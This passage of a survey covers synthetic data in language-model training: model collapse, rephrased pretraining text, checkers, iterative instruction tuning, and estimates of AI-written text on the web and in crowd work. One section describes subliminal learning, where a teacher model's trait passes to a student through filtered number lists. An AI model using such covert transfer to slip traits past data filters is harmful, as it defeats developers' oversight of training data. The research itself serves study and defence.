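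The two models' responses also became more alike when half the data was generated. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 for science prompts and from 0.88 to 0.93 for maths prompts. Without generated data, similarity fell for both kinds of prompt. If commercial models also become more alike in this way, people who ask several of them for a second opinion may get much the same answer.

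Wu and colleagues studied which patterns of learning between models are safe. They draw the models as points and add an arrow from one to another whenever the second learns from the first. Consider four models:

- Model A learns only from its own output.
- Model B learns from A and from real data.
- Model C learns from real data.
- Model D learns only from C.

A collapses, as in the original experiments. D never trains on real data but doesn't collapse, because C's errors stay small and so D's do too. Surprisingly, B collapses even though it gets new real data in every round. If half of B's data comes from A, B takes on half of A's error, or a quarter of A's squared error. A's error grows without limit, so B's does too.

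A model is safe from collapse only if every model it learns from, directly or indirectly, has some connection to a stable source. Real data is a stable source, and so is a model that nobody retrains, because its errors don't grow. Wu and colleagues proved this for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, assuming that each model trains only on the data it receives in that round. Training on data from earlier rounds as well would reduce the damage.

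### Evidence from pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from statistical models, small networks or fine-tuning. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, presents collapsebench, a program that runs the whole cycle of choosing data, training and generating, so that researchers can compare results under the same conditions. They used it to study continual pretraining, in which an existing language model is pretrained further on new text. Accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when a large share of the text was synthetic. Curating the synthetic text reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

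*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested whether a single round of training on synthetic text harms large-scale pretraining. Mixing rephrased web pages with natural text caused no visible harm at the scales tested and made the model learn faster. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when most of the training data was natural. The formula from *Strong Model Collapse* suggests a reason. A rephrased page keeps most of the content of the human original, so it probably differs less from real text, and more data may keep helping far beyond the size of any dataset in the study.

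## Generated text used on purpose to train large language models

Many developers now generate part of the text on which they pretrain their language models, because good human text is limited and a model learns less from each further pass over the same pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta, Virginia Tech and elsewhere, tests whether pretraining on generated text works. In controlled experiments, the researchers trained more than 1,000 models from scratch on different mixtures of web pages and generated text, using over 100,000 hours of graphics-card time.

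### Rewritten pages and new textbooks

Kang and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small chat model, to produce two kinds of text.

To produce rephrased text, the model rewrote a web page as either a Wikipedia-style article or a list of questions and answers. One page advertised an intercooler, a part that cools the air going into the engine, for old Porsches. The article version kept nearly all the facts and presented them in tidy paragraphs. The question-and-answer version was clumsier. It gave the standard part's cooling area as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", which was the page's description of the new part.

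To write a textbook, the seven-billion-parameter model first used a web page to draft an outline of a ten-chapter book for schoolchildren, students, experts or the general public. One outline was for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training. The model then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, without the page, so most of a chapter's content had to come from the model's training or be made up.

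### Which mixtures worked

The downstream models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers measured each model's loss on other human-written text, including books, research papers and Wikipedia articles.

| Training text | Compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
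| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of data |
| Two thirds rephrased pages | Similar to one third |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

A fivefold speed-up can correspond to a small improvement in loss, because loss falls slowly as data grows. Suppose the loss after *D* billion tokens of web text is 2 + *D*^−0.3. It is then 2.41 after 20 billion tokens and 2.25 after 100 billion. A mixture that reaches 2.25 after 20 billion tokens is five times as fast, but its loss at that point is only about 6% lower than web text's.

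The researchers fitted curves of this kind to their results and extended them to trillions of tokens and much larger models. The curves predicted the losses of the researchers' largest runs to within about half a per cent on average, but the comparisons far beyond the scale of those runs remain predictions.

The web text was also unfiltered, whereas developers normally discard the worst pages before training. Rewriting a page as a clean article removes menus, fragments and bad grammar, so part of the gain may come from cleaning that an ordinary filter could do with much less computation. The study did not test filtered web text for comparison.

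Kang and colleagues trained about 400 of the models on a finer range of mixtures to find the best share of generated text. For article-style rephrasing, the best share was consistently around 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs. The 30% is approximate because the shares they list for this search include none between 20% and 50%.

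It isn't obvious why training on a mixture of generated text and web pages should work better than training on either alone. The generated text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web pages. Of all the training sets, the web pages had word frequencies closest to those of the test texts, yet they did not produce the best models. Kang and colleagues suspect a trade-off between the quality of rephrased pages and the variety of web pages.

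With unlimited data and an infinitely large model, the curves give the lowest remaining loss when one third of the training data is article-style rephrasing, and that loss is lower than for web pages alone. In *Strong Model Collapse*, any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving, but the theorem compares synthetic data with real data that matches the test data. Here the real data is unfiltered web pages, which are a poor match for the books and research papers in the test data. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

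### Does a larger generator help?

Kang and colleagues also had three sizes of Llama 3 rephrase the same pages, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on mixtures with up to 20% of each. Text from the 8-billion-parameter generator was better training data than text from the 3-billion one. Text from the 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion model's, and its articles were consistently worse. They suggest that the largest model's output may have been less varied or had stylistic habits that the model trained on it picked up.

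Other work also suggests that rephrasing needs a competent generator but not a huge one. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), text rephrased by a one-billion-parameter model was useless and sometimes harmful. A huge model may be unnecessary because the original page supplies the facts and the generator only has to preserve them. Size probably matters more when the generator has to supply the content, as with textbooks or solutions to maths problems, but these experiments covered only rephrasing.

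### What developers report

*Kimi K2* (2025) is the technical report on a model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developers had a language model rewrite factual texts in various styles, passage by passage, and then checked that each new version meant the same as the original. They tried this on an early version of Kimi K2, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

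| Training text | Passes over it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Rewriting the text once brought most of the gain, and using ten different versions added another 1.5 points. For the full training run, the developers rewrote each large collection at most twice, and they also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes. Their description of the 15.5 trillion training tokens omits how many were rewritten and which model rewrote them.

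*K2-Horizon* (2026) is much more open. It presents six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which are unrelated to Kimi K2. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, nearly half of which is synthetic if all the generated text went into it. The corpus includes reasoning for 250 million maths problems and 259 million invented programming tasks.

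At that scale, the team worried most about repetition. Their programs combined independently chosen attributes in each prompt, as AttrPrompt did for news stories. For programming tasks alone, this gave the team 66 billion possible prompts. They checked the generated text for repetition by compressing it. Repetitive text shrinks more than varied text because a compression program can store a repeated pattern once and refer back to it. The final text shrank about as much as natural web pages and code.

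The K2-Horizon team also predicted that the mixture that worked best in models with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three for a model with 32 billion. Mathematical and instruction-style text helps small models quickly and then stops helping, while web text becomes more valuable as models grow. Kang's figure of 30% may therefore not hold for a frontier model. Still, the predicted gap between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points on the benchmark average, and the team credits most of its gains to new and varied data, most of it synthetic.

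*It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes models trained on no web text. The researchers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. In a fifth of the examples, the right response is to refuse, hedge or correct the question, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

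They compared three models with 600 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining text. The one trained on generated text beat those trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had received extra training in answering questions. However, the generated text had an advantage because the models that wrote it had learned from a frontier model, so it contains some of that model's knowledge as well as the contents of Wikipedia. The model trained on generated text was also weak on tests of broad knowledge of the web.

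Most developers disclose much less. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that the 8.2 trillion training tokens for the Korean company SK Telecom's model included synthetic data from open and in-house models. Moonshot's July 2026 announcement of Kimi K3 credits both a new architecture and "refined training and data recipes", so a reader can't tell how much the data contributed. According to *It's All Training*, many frontier laboratories have built their own synthetic datasets, none of which are public.

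The most informative experiment would train the same large model with and without generated text. But pretraining uses most of the computing budget, and developers settle the main decisions beforehand with small experiments, as the K2-Horizon team explains. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that generated text helps small models, but for the largest models they mostly know only that developers chose to use it.

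### What a checker adds

In the regression example of the previous section, the invented hotel prices could not improve the model because they contained no new information. But checking generated data can add information that the generator lacks. For example, running a program shows whether it works, which the model that wrote it may be unable to predict.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 solutions to maths problems, and 60% of them are right. A checker passes 90% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones.

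| | Written | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,200 | 1,080 |
| Wrong | 800 | 160 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,240 |

Of the 1,240 solutions kept, 1,080 (87%) are right. The next model can therefore learn from solutions that are better, on average, than the generator's full output.

The improvement comes entirely from the difference between the two pass rates. A checker that passed 90% of both right and wrong solutions would leave the share of right solutions at 60%. The result also depends on the share that were right before checking. If only 10% had been right, the original checker would have kept 180 right solutions and 360 wrong ones, so two thirds of the kept solutions would be wrong.

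Checkers are strongest in code and mathematics, where a computer can run a program against tests, compare a final answer with a known one, or verify a formal proof line by line. *It's All Training* took about 3,000 arithmetic problems, replaced the numbers at random and had a program recompute the answers. Tests can still miss a bug, however, and faulty reasoning can end in the right number.

Essays and replies to complaints usually can't be checked by running an automatic test, so the checker is often another language model, with the biases that LLM judges have. *Kimi K2* describes a similar split in a later stage of training, where the developers used automatic checks for tasks that allow them and the model's own critiques for open-ended tasks.

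### How selection narrows the data

A checker can also change which problems the next model sees. Suppose half of the 2,000 solutions in the example are for easy problems and 95% of those are right, while the other half are for hard problems and only 25% are right. Overall, 60% are still right, and the checker still keeps 1,240:

| | Written | Kept, right | Kept, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 1,000 | 855 | 10 |
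| Hard problems | 1,000 | 225 | 150 |

Hard problems now make up 30% of the data instead of 50%, and 40% of their solutions are wrong. If this happens in every round, the data will contain less and less of what the model most needs to learn. A developer can counter the shift by generating more attempts at the hard problems and keeping equal numbers of solutions to easy and hard problems, but this doesn't remove the wrong solutions. A judge that prefers polished articles would similarly reduce the share of jokes, dialect and blunt complaints in generated prose.

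Partly for this reason, the *K2-Horizon* team left most of their synthetic pretraining text unchecked. They did not compare the maths solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. In their view, a long solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and notation, and a mistake such as 2 + 2 = 5 is a single wrong token. Strict checking would discard the valid tokens too and make the data less varied. They removed only defects that affect many tokens, such as text that breaks off or repeats endlessly.

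The argument is reasonable for scattered errors during pretraining, when a model learns from trillions of tokens. It is weaker for errors that the generator makes consistently, since they won't cancel out. It is also weaker near the end of training, when a model learns from far fewer examples and they shape its final answers more directly.

### Repeated instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly writes its own training questions. They kept the original human data, added 500 generated questions in each of five rounds, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to check the answers. In each round, they fine-tuned the same base model afresh on all the data collected so far.

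The researchers tracked individual skills using a method from educational testing. A language model tags each question with the skills it requires, and a program uses the tested model's right and wrong answers to infer which skills that model has. If a model correctly answers questions about percentages but fails those that need both percentages and algebra, it probably lacks algebra skills. The program allows for a 10% chance that a model with all the necessary skills will slip and a 10% chance that a model without them will guess correctly.

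Training on ordinary synthetic data made Llama 3 8B better at some skills it already had, such as problems about money, and worse at some it lacked, such as algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a "polarization of competence". It resembles the example with easy and hard problems, but here the shift probably comes from the model's own choice of questions, because a model without guidance tends to write the kinds of questions it can already answer.

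Their remedy, KITE, works against this in two steps:

1. The model writes 2,000 questions aimed at its weakest skills. To make them less predictable, the program multiplies each token's probability by its rank raised to the power 0.75, and rescales the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-token example, this raises the rarest token, "that", from 8% to 14%.
2. The model answers each question ten times, and the program measures how much the plausible answers differ in meaning. It chooses 500 questions from the middle of the range. Where all the answers agree, the question is too easy or the model is confidently wrong, and where they disagree wildly, it is probably beyond the model.

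The table gives the average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and reasoning after five rounds. Self-Instruct is an older method in which a model writes new tasks from a few examples, without this targeting and selection.

| Model | Before | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
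| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Every model did worse when trained on the human data plus Self-Instruct questions than on the human data alone. Keeping the human data prevented a much larger loss, as the accumulation results would suggest, but it did not make the extra data useful. With KITE, the extra data gave all five models a small gain of 0.7 to 1.0 points over human data alone. In a longer run with Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose for nine rounds, by less each time.

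The choice of questions seems to matter most. GPT-5 mini checked the answers for every synthetic method, so the checking can't explain why KITE did better than the others. When Luo and colleagues stopped aiming the questions at weak skills, the average for Llama 3 8B fell to 43.2, slightly below where it had started. But they did not measure the individual skills again after training with KITE, so the higher averages are consistent with weak skills recovering but don't show it directly. The experiment isn't pure self-improvement, because some of GPT-5 mini's knowledge enters through the checked answers.

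### Traits hidden in numbers

Filtering generated data by content can miss traits that the generator passes on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, yet a student model fine-tuned on the numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), it requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and depends on the few tokens at which teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model's weights. With a medium-sized add-on, a Qwen student of a wolf-loving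 teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%. With a very large add-on the figure was 10%, and in their experiments full fine-tuning produced no such effect. The effect also mostly disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. Cloud and colleagues had got their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Nief, Fu and colleagues could not examine because its method is not public. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a direction in the teacher's internal activity, and reports that removing this direction when generating the data prevents the transfer. The risk therefore seems greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related model, and smaller when a new model trains from scratch on another model's text.

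## How much machine-written text is in data collected as human

Developers know which training text is machine-written when they generate it themselves. But they also train on web pages and answers from paid workers, and some of the people who write these now use chatbots without saying so.

### One page in ten, or one in three

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center looked for machine-written text on the web in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of the 49 snapshots that Common Crawl made of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. They used Open Pangram, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise machine-written text, to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). They counted a page as showing significant signs of AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2, so the count includes pages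 that a person wrote and a chatbot heavily edited.

In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

The first figure is lower because a snapshot of the web contains many pages that predate chatbots. For example, if 1% of the older pages are flagged by mistake, 35% of the newer pages are flagged, and about a quarter of all pages are newer, the overall rate is 10%.

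Nobody knows whether a quarter is right, because only 10% to 15% of the pages have a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center warns that the dated pages are not a random subset. News articles and blog posts usually carry a date, while a hotel's page about its rooms often doesn't. If half of all pages were newer than ChatGPT, only about 19% of the newer pages could have been flagged, and the dated pages would greatly overstate AI's share of recent writing. The 35% also comes from a small sample, because at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages have a date.

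### What the detector's mistakes can explain

The detector flagged 1.1% of .com pages in the first half of 2021, well before ChatGPT, and 9.4% in early 2026. If all the 2021 flags were mistakes, we can roughly estimate the true share for early 2026 with the formula used earlier to correct the rate of insulting speeches for a model's average errors. If the detector catches every AI page, the true share is (0.094 − 0.011) ÷ (1 − 0.011), or about 8.4%, so false positives explain only about one of the nine percentage points. If it misses a quarter of the AI pages, the true share is about 11%, so missed pages may matter more than false positives.

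False positives could explain the whole rise only if they had become more than eight times as common. People may have picked up some phrases from chatbots, which could make false positives more common, but hardly by that much. A commercial detector from the same company flagged very few of the early pages and also showed a clear rise. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages that Pew ran through both, with a kappa of 0.61.

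On university and government sites, however, mistakes by the detector could account for much of the result. In early 2026 it flagged 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages, compared with about 0.5% and 0.3% in 2021 and 2022. The .gov figure for 2026 comes from five flagged pages out of 669, and the detector would be expected to flag about two by mistake. These sites clearly contain much less flagged text than .com sites, but Pew's data can't show how fast the amount is growing there.

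### Other counts of the web

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at about 35% in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, but their figure is the share of newly published websites that a detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and used the oldest saved copy of each. They then ran the longest paragraph through Pangram's commercial detector, provided it had at least 100 words.

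The two results measure different things, although Pew presents them as broadly in line. Dolezal and colleagues estimated AI's share of new pages in mid-2025, while Pew's figure pools all pages dated since late 2022. If AI's share of new pages had risen steadily from zero to 35% by May 2025 and then stayed there, and each month had contributed the same number of dated pages, the pooled share in July 2026 would be about 23%. Pew's 35% therefore suggests that AI's share of new pages has kept growing, or that the dated pages are mostly recent or unusually likely to be machine-written.

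The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher figures for the web as a whole. It analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' errors.

| Study | Pages | Text examined | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Whole page | 10% |
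| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Whole page | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Main text | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | Main text | 33% |

Pew found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues found it on 33%, though both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. The figures differ partly because Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which were 58% of pages in the archive. If that proportion also applies to English pages, and none of the excluded pages contained AI text, their figure for all English pages would be 19%, still almost twice Pew's.

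The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team set the detector and whether it corrected for missed text. At the setting Visokay and colleagues chose, Open Pangram flagged 5.2% of .com pages from before 2022, about five times Pew's rate, and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. These flags were almost certainly mistakes, because Pangram's newest commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same period. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated a separate false-positive rate for each kind of page and corrected for it.

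The researchers could not measure how much AI text the detector misses on real web pages, because nobody knows for certain which recent pages are machine-written. They relied instead on test collections, in which Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English AI text. The published range for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, depends on how well those collections represent the web, so the true share is more uncertain than that narrow range implies. Together, the three studies suggest that between a tenth and a third of English web pages now contain a substantial amount of machine-written text, and that the share is rising.

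AI text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes the sites of dog walkers and roofing contractors, and on 11.6% of pages in the most-linked group, which includes the sites of the Internet Archive and Harvard.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

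Paid workers can finish more tasks in an hour if they use a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how many do. In June 2023 they paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT and on others ChatGPT had written for the study. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries as synthetic, or 15 at a stricter threshold, which gives the often-quoted range of 33% to 46%.

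The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labelled all five as human. With only 46 summaries, though, statistical uncertainty alone means the machine-written share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

A month later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% without precautions. It fell to 16% when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which workers couldn't copy as text. Of 31 workers who had almost certainly used a model, for example because they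 had pasted in parts of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

The synthetic summaries in that study kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones, so they were better by that measure. They were also much more alike. A developer who paid for the summaries to train a summariser might accept them, but a researcher studying how people summarise would have to discard them.

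More recent estimates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of language model use, such as pasted answers. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific used a model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a model. Still, the difference is too large for a single percentage to describe crowd work as a whole.

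*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. More than half of those 44 removed the answers, but six kept at least some of them in the data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 people who filled in the survey said they had used generative AI to do so.

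These studies all concern written answers. There is far less evidence about workers who only choose a label, such as "positive", because they produce no text for a detector to examine. No participant in Xu and Malkin's survey seemed to use an agent that operates the browser on its own, but such agents have since become widely available. When the researchers tried several, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, though their behaviour varied.

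Machine-made labels do particular damage when a researcher needs human labels to check a model. In an earlier example, a model found insults in 30% of 10,000 speeches. On a sample of 500, it found them in 28% and people found them in 22%, so the corrected estimate was 24%. Now suppose a third of the people's labels, chosen at random, secretly came from the same model. The "human" rate on the sample rises to 24%, and the corrected estimate becomes

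30% + (24% − 28%) = 26%

Because some of the human labels were copied from the model, its measured error is a third lower than its true error. Copying also makes the model seem to agree with people more than it does, so as more labels are copied, the check becomes less independent while its results look better.

### From web pages to training data

Even if 24% of web pages contain AI text, the share of AI text in a new model's training tokens may differ, because developers discard most of the data they collect. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters behind two popular datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, remove about 90% of the data.

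The share of pages with AI text after filtering depends on which pages the filter keeps. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages contain AI text and the filter keeps 100 pages in total. If it keeps 5% of the AI pages, they make up 12 of the 100, but if it scores their tidy paragraphs highly and keeps 15%, they make up 36. The three web studies measured pages before this kind of filtering, so they can't show which figure is closer to the real one.

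Even without filtering, AI text's share of tokens would differ from its share of pages. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30% of long pages and 15% of short ones, which would make its share of tokens higher than its share of pages. But people may have written much of a flagged page, which would lower the token share. In a test on documents that people and models had written together, Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of those in which the model had produced less than a quarter of the tokens.

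Filters also let some obvious nonsense through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense text generated by a statistical model much simpler than an LLM. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 of these pages, and one was in FineWeb, a public training dataset. That page included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page among hundreds of millions does no harm, but fluent text from a modern chatbot would be much harder to filter out.

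People often select and edit machine-written text before publishing it. A hotel owner who asks a chatbot for three descriptions of the pool, picks the best and corrects the opening hours has checked the output and added a fact the model didn't have. The collapse experiments mostly used unselected output, and older human writing stays on the web, so the runaway decline seen when generated text replaced human text is less likely. But some sites presumably publish generated pages that nobody has read, and the prevalence studies don't distinguish these from pages a person has checked.

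The more plausible danger is a loss of variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that the AI pages in their samples were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than the human pages, and much more positive in tone. They found no significant evidence that factual errors or uniformity of style increased with the amount of AI text. They expect AI text to affect models mainly through pretraining, because later stages mostly use newly made data. The studies of crowd workers give reason to doubt this, since some of that new data may come from people who paste in a chatbot's answers.

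### Do newer crawls make worse training data?

A direct test would train identical models on equal amounts of text from older and newer crawls, filtered the same way, and compare the results. The prevalence studies did not include such a test. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) comes closer. It studies how much low-quality web text harms a model, and finds that filtering seems to matter less as computing power grows. But its web pages date from before 2023 and probably include little AI text, so the result may not hold for a 2026 crawl.

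Even a direct comparison of models trained on older and newer crawls would be hard to interpret. Common Crawl can't collect pages from sites that block it, and its crawling policy has changed, so a newer crawl could be worse for reasons unrelated to chatbots. It would also contain more recent facts, which could raise a model's scores on some tests. A fairer comparison would take pages from a single crawl and vary only the share that a detector flags, although the detector's mistakes would then affect which pages the models train on.
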